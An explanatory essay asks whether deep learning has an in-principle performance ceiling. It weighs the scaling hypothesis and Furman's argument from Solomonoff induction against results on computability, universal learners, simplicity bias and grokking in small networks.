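# Does deep learning have a ceiling? The scaling hypothesis, the argument from Solomonoff induction, and the practical limits

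## What does the scaling hypothesis claim, and what would a ceiling be?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that known deep learning methods keep gaining general capability as parameters, data and computation grow. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind systems such as ChatGPT, and over the past decade developers have improved it largely by scaling it up. Researchers disagree about how long that can go on, partly because money, chips, electricity and text are finite, and partly because the method itself might have a limit that no amount of resources would remove. In January 2026 the researcher Zach Furman argued that there is no reason in principle to expect such a limit. He based his argument on a comparison between deep learning and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction from the 1960s.

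### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The weights are the network's parameters. They start out random, so an untrained network produces nonsense.

Training changes the parameters by gradient descent. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's predictions are. For each parameter, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

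new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

The computer repeats this over and over on fresh batches of data.

The first and broadest stage of training a language model is pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. Developers then use other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), these later techniques mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created.

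The penalty for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that after the text "She put the ice cream in the", a model gives "freezer" a probability of 1/2, "bowl" 1/4 and "car" 1/64. If the next word is "freezer", the penalty is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. If it is "bowl", the penalty is 2 bits, and if it is "car", 6 bits. A model that was certain of the right word would have a penalty of 0. The loss is the average of these penalties over a large amount of text that the model has not seen. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 1 bit gives a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to guessing a coin toss, and a loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, which is equivalent to choosing blindly among eight words.

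### From falling loss to general intelligence

The weak form of the scaling hypothesis is that loss keeps falling predictably as parameters, data and computation grow, and the strong form is that this growth produces general intelligence. Two essays did the most to spread these ideas.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) identified a pattern in seventy years of AI research: building in human knowledge helped at first and then plateaued, while methods that could use more computation kept improving as computation became cheaper. In chess, programs that encoded human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily".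 His argument generalises from history without explaining why learning should keep scaling, and it is not specific to language models, about which he has become sceptical.

The writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), was responding to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that May. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Many researchers expected diminishing returns at that size. Instead the loss fell about as far as the trend from smaller models implied, and GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, something OpenAI had not designed it to do. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that, given an architecture that engineers can enlarge more or less uniformly, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well across all the tasks and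 data. (Gwern also speaks of a "weak scaling hypothesis", meaning the view, which the essay attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers must invent the modules of a brain one by one and then enlarge each. That is a different idea from the weak form, which concerns only the loss.)

Gwern's pretraining thesis is that better prediction of text should lead to intelligence. Gwern argues for it by following a model through its training, using rough figures as illustration.

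| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| about 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals |
| a little under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| about 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Human performance at the same task |

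The harder a pattern is to learn, the fewer bits a model saves by learning it. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" after the text has named a woman wastes one bit, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over a sentence of about seventy characters. Forgetting that somebody died ten sentences ago wastes ten-thousandths of a bit or less. Gwern infers that the remaining gap between a good model and a human reader must consist of such things as causality, common sense and the schemes of people in a story, so a model that closed the gap would have had to master them.

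Gwern had found this argument impossible to refute but hard to believe. The doubt had some basis, since the argument establishes that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that training would ever reach that loss. GPT-3's results changed Gwern's mind, and two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) judged that the hypothesis "holds up".

Later models have strengthened the link between loss and ability without making it predictable. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models with a loss below 0.8 showed what OpenAI calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. One can therefore accept the weak form and still be badly wrong about what a model with a given loss will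 be able to do. An early sceptic's essay, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, treated continued loss scaling as only the first step in the enthusiasts' argument, and forecast that GPT-3's successors would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. That forecast was wrong. OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

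Ability can also rise while the loss hardly moves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. One version of the strong form allows for this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, which says that only about seven things matter. They include raw computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that developers can keep scaling. Predicting text is one such objective, and reinforcement learning supplies others. Amodei sees the same kind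 of scaling in both. The loss and ability could therefore have different limits, though most of the theory concerns the loss.

### What counts as a ceiling

An in-principle ceiling is a level of performance that a method could not pass with any amount of resources, although some other possible learner could. Because lower loss is better, a ceiling on performance takes the form of a floor under the loss. The loss of a method with resources *r* splits into parts:

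loss(*r*) = *H* + *C* + *S*(*r*)

*H* is the irreducible loss, which even the best possible predictor would have because the data are partly unpredictable. *C* is the extra loss this method would have even with unlimited resources. *S*(*r*) is the further loss from having only finite resources *r*, and it shrinks towards zero as *r* grows. The method has an in-principle ceiling exactly when *C* is greater than zero.

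Suppose that, across all text, the ice cream sentence continues with "freezer" half the time, "bowl" a quarter of the time and "car" a quarter of the time. The best possible predictor gives exactly those probabilities, so its average loss, *H*, is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Another predictor looks only at the last word, "the". If each of the three nouns follows "the" once in every 1,024 cases, this predictor's loss is 10 bits whichever noun comes next. More text will make its estimate of 1/1,024 more exact but won't help it otherwise. *C* is therefore 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 bits, and the predictor has a ceiling.

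N-gram models, which predict from a fixed number of preceding words, are predictors of this type and were standard for decades. According to Gwern, they fall behind neural networks at around 2 bits per character, because they can memorise longer and longer chunks of text but cannot learn to close a bracket or a quotation that opened too far back.

People often mistake the unpredictability of the data, *H*, for a ceiling. On a record of fair coin tosses, no learner can average less than one bit of loss per toss. Nobody knows the value of *H* for real text, a weakness of the loss measure that OpenAI acknowledges, as The Vanguard USA reports. A loss curve that flattens may therefore be approaching *H*, with nothing left to learn, or it may have reached a ceiling. Human readers provide a partial check. If they can reach about 0.7 bits per character, *H* is no higher than that, and a method that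 stayed at 1 bit regardless of its size would have a ceiling.

Slow returns are different from a fixed limit. An n-gram model has no fixed limit if its window widens as the supply of text grows, but its returns are slow because the number of possible contexts grows so fast. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word contexts, and each further word multiplies that number by 50,000. Neural networks do far better, but their returns are still slow. Gwern calculated from the 2020 trend that a thousand times GPT-3's computation would lower its loss from 1.73 to 1.24, and that human-level prediction might take 2.2 million times as much computation as GPT-3. Gwern called that last extrapolation irresponsible. Even if it is right, it shows only that human-level prediction would take a huge amount of computation, not that deep learning has a ceiling.

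Progress could also stall because resources run out and *r* stops growing. In 2025, GPT-4.5 disappointed and GPT-5 used less computation in pretraining than its predecessor, which seemed to support headlines from late 2024 that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) offered another explanation: a run on the old trend would have tied up around half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months, and researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which fits a pause better than a ceiling.

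Gwern's old worries about the pretraining thesis fall under these headings. Training might need more text than exists, which would be a shortage. Models might have to be a hundred orders of magnitude larger, which would be an extreme case of slow returns. Or abstraction might require an entirely different architecture, which would be a ceiling, because current models would saturate at poor performance whatever anyone did.

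### Furman's argument

A scaling curve cannot by itself rule out a ceiling, because it covers only the models built so far. Furman gives a different kind of argument in the discussion under his essay on deep learning as program synthesis, meaning a search for simple programs that explain the data. The steps of his argument are as follows.

1. Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every program consistent with the data and giving shorter programs more weight, is a provably optimal way to learn. It has no in-principle ceiling.
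2. Deep learning is a workable approximation to Solomonoff induction.
3. If a method is a workable approximation to a learner without a ceiling, there is no in-principle reason to expect the method to have one.
4. So there is no in-principle reason to expect a hard ceiling on deep learning, and the default expectation shifts toward continued scaling.

Furman does not state premise 3, the step from the ideal to its approximation, but the conclusion does not follow without it. He puts premise 2 as an "if" in this passage, though he plainly thinks it is roughly true.

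Furman's conclusion is a default expectation, to be held until there is a particular reason to drop it, and "no reason to expect a ceiling" is a weaker claim than "no ceiling". He says outright that scaling might not work, since efficiency limits, data constraints and "a thousand practical issues could intervene". In the terms used for the loss, his conclusion is about *C* alone. His argument doesn't show how fast *S*(*r*) shrinks or how large *r* can become, and it doesn't predict a date or a level of ability. He also grants that the scaling hypothesis remains controversial, and that there is "quite a substantial gap" between gradient descent and the kind of learning that Solomonoff induction performs.

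The word "workable" matters because computer science has many algorithms that are universal in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Gwern's doubts about the pretraining thesis began with this observation. A proof that such an algorithm has no ceiling is little help in predicting what the next data centre will make possible.

The argument therefore leaves several questions open. What does the proof of optimality guarantee, and compared with which other methods? Does a network trained by gradient descent behave like Solomonoff induction in the ways that matter? If so, does it also have no ceiling, or could an approximation always fall short of the ideal by a fixed amount? Even if there is no ceiling, how quickly do the returns to scale diminish? Can the training data run out, and can a shortage of computing power, energy or money, or a decision by governments, stop scaling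 first? What has happened to the returns by late 2026, and why do people who have seen the same results still disagree about what will happen next?

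## What does Solomonoff induction guarantee?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. The method is very general because a computer can store text, pictures or share prices as strings of 0s and 1s, so a method that predicts the next bit well can predict all of them. Furman's first premise is that Solomonoff induction is provably optimal. The proofs are short and sound, but they compare it only with predictors that a computer can run, and no computer can run Solomonoff induction itself.

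### Programs as hypotheses

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Solomonoff induction uses an idealised universal computer that reads its program one bit at a time, prints its output one bit at a time, and never changes what it has printed. Each program is a hypothesis about the data. For example, a program that prints 010101 and so on for ever is the hypothesis that 0s and 1s alternate.

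Suppose that someone writes the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of hitting on a particular program of 10 bits is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the chance of hitting on a particular program of 20 bits is about one in a million. The universal prior, written *M*, gives each sequence *x* the probability that a computer with such a random program prints something that starts with *x*:

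*M*(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length of *p*), over all programs *p* whose output starts with *x*

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit the computer reads before it finishes printing *x*. Otherwise it could count the same program many times, with different extra bits at the end.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then *M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1. In effect, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match the data and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. A computer with only five programs can serve as an example.

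| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 16/64 | 000000… |
| B | 3 | 8/64 | 010101… |
| C | 5 | 2/64 | 010110… |
| D | 6 | 1/64 | 010111… |
| E | 6 | 1/64 | 010100… |

If the data so far are 0101, program A is ruled out, and the others have a total weight of 12/64. B and E, with 9/64 between them, output 0 next, while C and D, with 3/64, output 1. The method gives 0 a probability of 9/12, or 75%. If the next bit is 0, only B and E remain, and the probability that a 1 follows is 8/9. If a 1 does follow, E is ruled out too, and B is the only program left.

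These programs are deterministic, whereas a weather forecaster might give rain a probability of 70%. A program can represent such probabilities by reading further random bits and turning them into output with the right frequencies. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains that *M* equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted mixture that includes every probability distribution a computer can calculate, and therefore every predictor it can run. The weight of each distribution is 2^(−*K*), where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

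### The regret bound

A predictor's total loss on a sequence depends only on the probability it gives the whole sequence. If it gives three successive symbols the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, it gives the whole sequence a probability of 1/16, and its total loss is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits, which is −log₂(1/16).

Now take any computable predictor *q*. It is one ingredient of the mixture, with weight 2^(−*K*(*q*)), and the other ingredients can only add to the total. So

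*M*(*x*) ≥ 2^(−*K*(*q*)) × *q*(*x*)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the regret bound:

total loss of *M* on *x* ≤ total loss of *q* on *x* + *K*(*q*)

This holds up to a constant that depends on the computer. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a one-line proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. In the toy example, program B predicts the alternating sequence perfectly, so its loss is zero. Since B is 3 bits long, the mixture can lose at most 3 bits in total. It loses 1.22 bits at the second symbol, when A still has most of the weight, then 0.42 at the fifth, 0.17 at the sixth, and nothing after that.

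The bound holds for every sequence, including one designed to fool the method. It compares two predictors on the same data, so it doesn't depend on the world being simple. If the data are pure noise, both predictors do badly. Simplicity affects only how useful the bound is, because the bound is very loose if every good predictor of the data is an enormous program.

Solomonoff induction has the lowest possible average loss if nature picks its laws at random and each extra bit of complexity halves a law's chances. Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted mixture minimises the average loss on data that come from its own components in proportion to their weights. They use this as a model of training, where an experimenter can choose the source of the data. Using it to argue that the method suits the real world is circular, because that requires assuming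 that the world has the same bias towards simplicity as the method. If the prior favoured complicated laws instead, the same proof would show that preferring them was optimal.

Suppose a computable predictor takes 1,000 bits to write down. Over a million symbols, Solomonoff induction can do worse than this predictor by at most 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001 bits per symbol. Over a thousand symbols the bound is 1 bit per symbol, which is useless if the symbols are bits, because random guessing meets the same bound. The bound shrinks towards zero as the data grow, so Solomonoff induction has no ceiling in the sense that no computable predictor can beat it by a fixed amount per symbol for ever.

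A trained neural network is a very long program. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, so the bound relative to the trained network would fall to 0.001 bits per symbol only after 2.8 quadrillion symbols. A program that starts with an untrained network and trains it on the data as they arrive would be far shorter, because it needs only the code for the network and for gradient descent.

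### The bound on squared error

Another guarantee concerns how close the method's probabilities come to the true ones. Solomonoff proved it 14 years after he published the method, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Suppose that the data come from some computable probability distribution μ. At each step, take the difference between the method's probability and the true probability for each possible symbol, square the differences and add them up. The expected total over all steps, however many there are, satisfies

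total squared error ≤ *K*(μ) × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × *K*(μ)

If the true source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the expected total squared error is at most 693. On a binary sequence, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total (0.01 for each of the two symbols), so the method can be that far off at most about 35,000 times on average, even over infinitely many predictions. The errors must therefore approach zero.

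Unlike the regret bound, this bound assumes that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg considers that assumption hard to evaluate. Hutter shows that the method can work without it in many cases. For example, a coin may have a bias that no program can calculate, but a simple computable predictor can still learn it from the tosses, and the method does about as well as that predictor.

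The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter considers a long run of 1s, such as a record of days on which the sun has risen. After such a run, the probability of a 0 on day *n* is roughly 2^(−*K*(*n*)), which is small for most days but larger when *n* has a short description. Solomonoff induction therefore gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 1,048,576 (2²⁰) than on most nearby days.

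The bound on total errors can also be very pessimistic once the predictor has seen some data. In another of Hutter's examples, every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The basic bound allows up to about a million errors. A refined bound replaces *K*(μ) with the complexity of the source given the data so far. After the first picture, the rule "repeat the picture" takes only a few bits to describe, so the refined bound allows only a few more errors.

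If only part of the data follows a rule, the guarantee can be much weaker. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11 00, every second bit repeats the one before it, and the other bits can be anything, even a sequence no computer could generate. The errors on the repeated bits still shrink to zero, but the bound on their total grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule, according to *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026). For a 20-bit program, the bound could be on the order of a million instead of 20.

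### The choice of computer

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. If an interpreter *c* bits long lets one universal computer run another's programs, no program needs to be more than *c* bits longer on the first computer than on the second. This is the invariance theorem, and it means that changing the computer changes the bounds by at most a constant. The interpreter could be, for example, a LISP program that runs code for the other machine. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Kolmogorov expected reasonable computers to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

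The theory does not limit the choice to reasonable computers. The table shows the worst-case gap, in bits per symbol, between Solomonoff induction and a 1,000-bit rival, first on a computer that suits the rival and then on one that needs a 100,000-bit translator.

| Symbols of data | Without a translator | With a 100,000-bit translator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
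| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001 | about 0.0001 |

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than *m* bits, the bound allows a mistake at each of the first *m* steps. One can always design a universal computer on which the shortest program is that long.

The choice of computer can reverse a prediction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a run of ten 0s. In Python, a program that prints 0 for ever takes two short lines, while a program that prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever needs a counter and a second loop. The first program is shorter, so the next bit should be a 0. But on a computer for which "ten 0s and then 1s" is a basic instruction, the second program is shorter, and the method can favour a 1. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's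 invented colour "grue", which applies to green things observed so far and to blue things not yet observed.

The usual defence is that more data will outweigh any choice of computer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method succeeds in the limit even with terrible choices. Hutter concedes that predictions on short sequences can be arbitrary, and suggests putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the data so that the sequence is never short. That would help a great deal with reasonable computers. But Sterkenburg explains that the order of the choices matters. The difference per symbol between two computers fixed in advance vanishes as the data grow, but once the data are fixed, however long they are, somebody can still choose a computer that gives almost any result.

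In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find a natural computer mathematically. He let universal computers emulate one another at random and gave the most weight to those that are easiest to emulate. He proved that no stable set of weights exists for all computers, and his analysis of why suggests that any other attempt to remove the constant would also fail.

### Why no computer can run the method

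To calculate *M*(*x*) exactly, a computer would have to find every program that prints *x*. It can run all programs in rotation and add the weight of each one that succeeds. But a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may print *x* later or may loop forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. The running total rises towards *M*(*x*), but nobody can know how much is still missing. The predictions are even harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two unfinished totals and can rise or fall as they grow. A short program that prints *x*1 after a trillion steps can change the prediction from almost certainly 0 to almost certainly 1.

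A better design cannot avoid this limit. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg's version of Putnam's argument runs as follows.

1. Take any computable predictor.
2. Build a sequence by asking the predictor, at each step, for its probabilities and then writing down whichever bit it considers less likely. If there is a tie, pick either.
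3. The sequence is computable, because the predictor is.
4. The predictor gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit per symbol for ever.
5. Another program, which runs the same predictor and always says the opposite, predicts the sequence perfectly.

Laplace's rule is a simple case. After *k* 1s in *n* bits, it gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next bit is a 1. We can build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the rule gives the lower probability, and choosing 0 when the two are tied. Both bits start with a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The rule then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 1. The counts are level again, so the third bit is 0, and the sequence is 010101 and so on. Program B in the toy example predicts this sequence without error, while Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability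 above 1/2.

Every predictor that a computer can run therefore has an in-principle ceiling on some sequence. But the sequence is contrived. It depends on the predictor, and producing it by this recipe takes at least as much computation as running the predictor.

Sterkenburg shows that Solomonoff and Levin's approach does not escape the original argument. They widened the class of hypotheses to include distributions that a computer can only approximate from below. This wider class contains *M* itself, but the predictions that follow from *M* cannot be approximated from below. If they could, a computer could generate a sequence by writing 1s until the approximation gives another 1 a probability above one half, then writing a 0, and repeating. The sequence would be computable, yet the predictions would never settle on the right answers. Loosening the definition of computability further brings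 the original argument back.

Anyone using the method must also decide when to stop improving the approximation and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make it, no computer can carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction.

Neth raises a related dilemma. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that it depends on the choice of computer by saying that different versions of the method converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that it is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But the approximations do not always converge, so defenders cannot combine the two answers. Furman's first premise is true of the ideal method, but it does not automatically hold for any method a computer can run.

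### Does the method justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight, so its guarantees can seem to prove that the advice is sound. In the slides *Occam's data-compressor*, Sterkenburg lays out the argument that because predictors of this type prefer simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, a preference for simplicity is reliable.

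Sterkenburg objects that the preference for simplicity does not produce the reliability. The proof of the regret bound requires only that every computable predictor has some weight above zero, and program length is one of many ways to assign the weights. He cites a theorem that replacing the fair coin tosses with almost any other computable source of random bits yields the same family of predictors, though weight then no longer tracks length. Directly assigning any computable set of positive weights to the hypotheses also yields that family. Whether the method counts as favouring simplicity thus depends on how one writes it down.

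Infinitely many hypotheses have to share a total weight of at most 1, so nearly all of them must get very little, and any workable scheme has to favour some hypotheses that come early in a list. Hutter also proves that no other reasonable prior gives better bounds, apart from a constant. But that constant is roughly the length of the program that describes the other prior, so it still depends on the choice of computer. The theory shows that a learner loses little by favouring programs that are short on a given machine, but not that the real world favours the programs that people find simple. Sterkenburg has similar doubts about treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning.

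### Versions that a computer can run

Levin's universal search runs every program, giving shorter ones more computing time. In phase *i*, it runs each program of length ℓ ≤ *i* bits for 2^(*i*−ℓ) steps, so a program that needs *t* steps finishes in about phase ℓ + log₂ *t*. The search is guaranteed to find any solution that a short, fast program can produce. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes it as an optimal way to approximate Solomonoff induction.

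The search time grows exponentially with the length of the program. Suppose the right program is 100 bits long, which is less than 13 characters of ordinary text, and runs for about a million steps. The program finishes in phase 120. By the end of that phase, the search has used about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, which would take about ten trillion years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second.

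The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, builds running time into the weights. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it along with a variant of their own, in which

weight of a program = 2^(−length) / running time

Doubling a program's running time thus lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. They prove a guarantee for their variant on data from any source that a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. If such a source is deterministic, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of that length. For Schmidhuber's version, they prove a guarantee only for deterministic sequences.

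Both versions are computable, but calculating Schmidhuber's can take exponential time, and the known procedure for the variant takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Filan and colleagues use a form of Putnam's argument to prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, a fast program could always output the bit to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor would then make a mistake at every step on a sequence that it should learn quickly. Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time on sequences that are easy to compute, but the running time of Filan and colleagues' procedure includes a factor of 2 to the power of twice the program's length, which is about 10⁶⁰ for a 100-bit program.

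The learner in Nakkiran's *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (2021) is the most relevant of these to scaling, because its guarantee concerns how fast errors fall as the amount of data grows. It learns from *n* independent examples drawn from a fixed source, such as labeled pictures.

1. List the first log *n* possible programs.
2. Run each one as a learning algorithm on 99% of the examples, within a set time limit.
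3. Test the resulting predictors on the other 1%.
4. Keep the best.

Let *G*(*n*) be the error rate of any rival learning algorithm that keeps to the same time limit, and *G*\*(*n*) the error rate of Nakkiran's learner. For large enough *n*,

*G*\*(*n*) ≤ *G*(0.99*n*) + 15 × √(log log *n* / *n*)

If the rival's error falls in proportion to *n*^(−α), with α below 1/2, the universal learner's error eventually falls at least as fast, and the learner takes only slightly longer than the time limit. The rivals include every method not yet invented, and a program containing GPT-3's exact weights.

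A "large enough *n*" can be too large to reach in practice, because the learner tries the *k*th program on its list only once *n* exceeds *e*ᵏ. There are about 2,000 programs of up to 10 bits, so a 10-bit program might be around the thousandth on the list. The learner would not reach it until it had about 10⁴³⁴ examples, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Nakkiran's result is compatible with the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learner is best on every problem. Those theorems fix the amount of data, *n*, before choosing a problem on which the learner does badly, and there may well be such a problem for every *n*. Nakkiran fixes the problem and the rival learner first, then lets the amount of data grow. This makes the best possible rate of improvement surprisingly easy to guarantee. But a method with that guarantee can still be useless on any amount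 of data that anyone will ever collect, so Nakkiran asks how else researchers should measure progress in learning.

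## Does deep learning behave like Solomonoff induction?

Furman's second premise is that deep learning is a workable approximation to Solomonoff induction. He claims that, among the many functions that fit the data, training settles on ones that a short program could compute. Gradient descent would then reach a similar result to Solomonoff induction without listing programs and weighing them. For this to be true, networks must be able to represent a wide range of programs, and training must favour the simpler functions that fit the data, a tendency called simplicity bias. Networks can certainly represent many programs. Small experiments also show a simplicity bias, but the evidence from large models is thin, and the proofs so far deal with idealised forms of training.

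### What can a network represent?

A neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, given enough units. People often cite this result, the universal approximation theorem, to explain why neural networks work. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, call this explanation misleading because methods as crude as histograms can do the same.

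The theorem also gives no limit on how many parameters a network may need. In 1989 DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved that any continuous method of approximating all smooth functions of *d* inputs to within error ε needs roughly ε^(−*d*/*r*) parameters, where *r* measures how smooth the functions are. With ε = 0.1 and *r* = 1, functions of twenty inputs require about 10²⁰ parameters, and a photograph has thousands or millions of inputs. Networks of a practical size can therefore succeed only if the functions people want them to learn are special in some way.

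Furman suggests that these functions break down into small steps, as programs do. A Boolean circuit is a set of simple gates, each combining two or three bits, and a network can reproduce any such circuit with a number of units that grows only polynomially with the number of gates. So if a task has an efficient circuit, a network of reasonable size can compute the same function. Some functions also take few parameters to represent in a deep network but exponentially many in a shallow one, and these tend to be functions computed step by step. Most of these examples are mathematical constructions, so they provide little evidence about photographs or text. A network may also never learn the right program, even if it can represent it.

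### Random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One of their networks learned to label every training image correctly and got about 86% of new images right. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same network in the same way. It again learned all 50,000 labels, but it got only about 10% of new images right, no better than guessing.

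Classical learning theory held that models succeed on new data because their capacity is limited. A model too small to memorise its examples has to find a pattern in them. This network was large enough to memorise pure noise, yet it found the pattern when the labels contained one, so something other than limited capacity must have been responsible.

Solomonoff induction would behave the same way. Each random label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so almost any set of 50,000 random labels needs a program of about 166,000 bits, which essentially just lists them. The true labels depend on the content of the pictures, so a shorter program may well exist for them, and a learner that favours short programs would find it. But a learner that favoured smooth functions, or any other kind that suits photographs, could produce the same two results. The experiment therefore shows that training has a helpful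 bias, but not that the bias is towards short programs.

Later work has partly explained where this bias comes from. In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues replaced gradient descent with random sampling on small problems. They drew weights at random until a network fitted the training data, and the networks they found this way also did well on new data. Much of the bias must therefore come from how weights translate into functions. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that helps explain this. In a wide network, a disproportionately large share of the possible weights produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so a random draw is more likely to produce one. Narrow networks are related to short programs, since a small network can encode a small circuit, but the two are not equivalent.

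### A network that memorises first and generalises later

The best evidence that training can find an actual algorithm comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on some of the entries in tables of such operations. The networks soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on the other entries. Much later in training, they began to get those right too. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking.

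Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had learned to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and they trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800. The trained network worked as follows.

1. It turned each number *a* into a point on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/113, for a few whole numbers *k*.
2. It combined the sines and cosines of the two angles, using the identities of school trigonometry, to get the sine and cosine of their sum.
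3. It gave each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), added up over the values of *k*, and chose the answer with the highest score.

The correct answer, 7, scores 1 for every *k*. With *k* = 1 alone, the answer 8 scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. With *k* = 40, it scores −0.61, so adding the scores for both values of *k* gives the correct answer a total of 2 and the answer 8 a total of 0.39. Nanda and colleagues found each of these steps in the weights, and confirmed that they mattered by removing parts of the computation and watching performance change.

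Storing 3,800 answers at 6.8 bits each takes about 26,000 bits. The trigonometric method is far more compact, and it works for all 12,769 pairs. It began to form well before the network's answers on new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came as the memorised answers faded from the weights.

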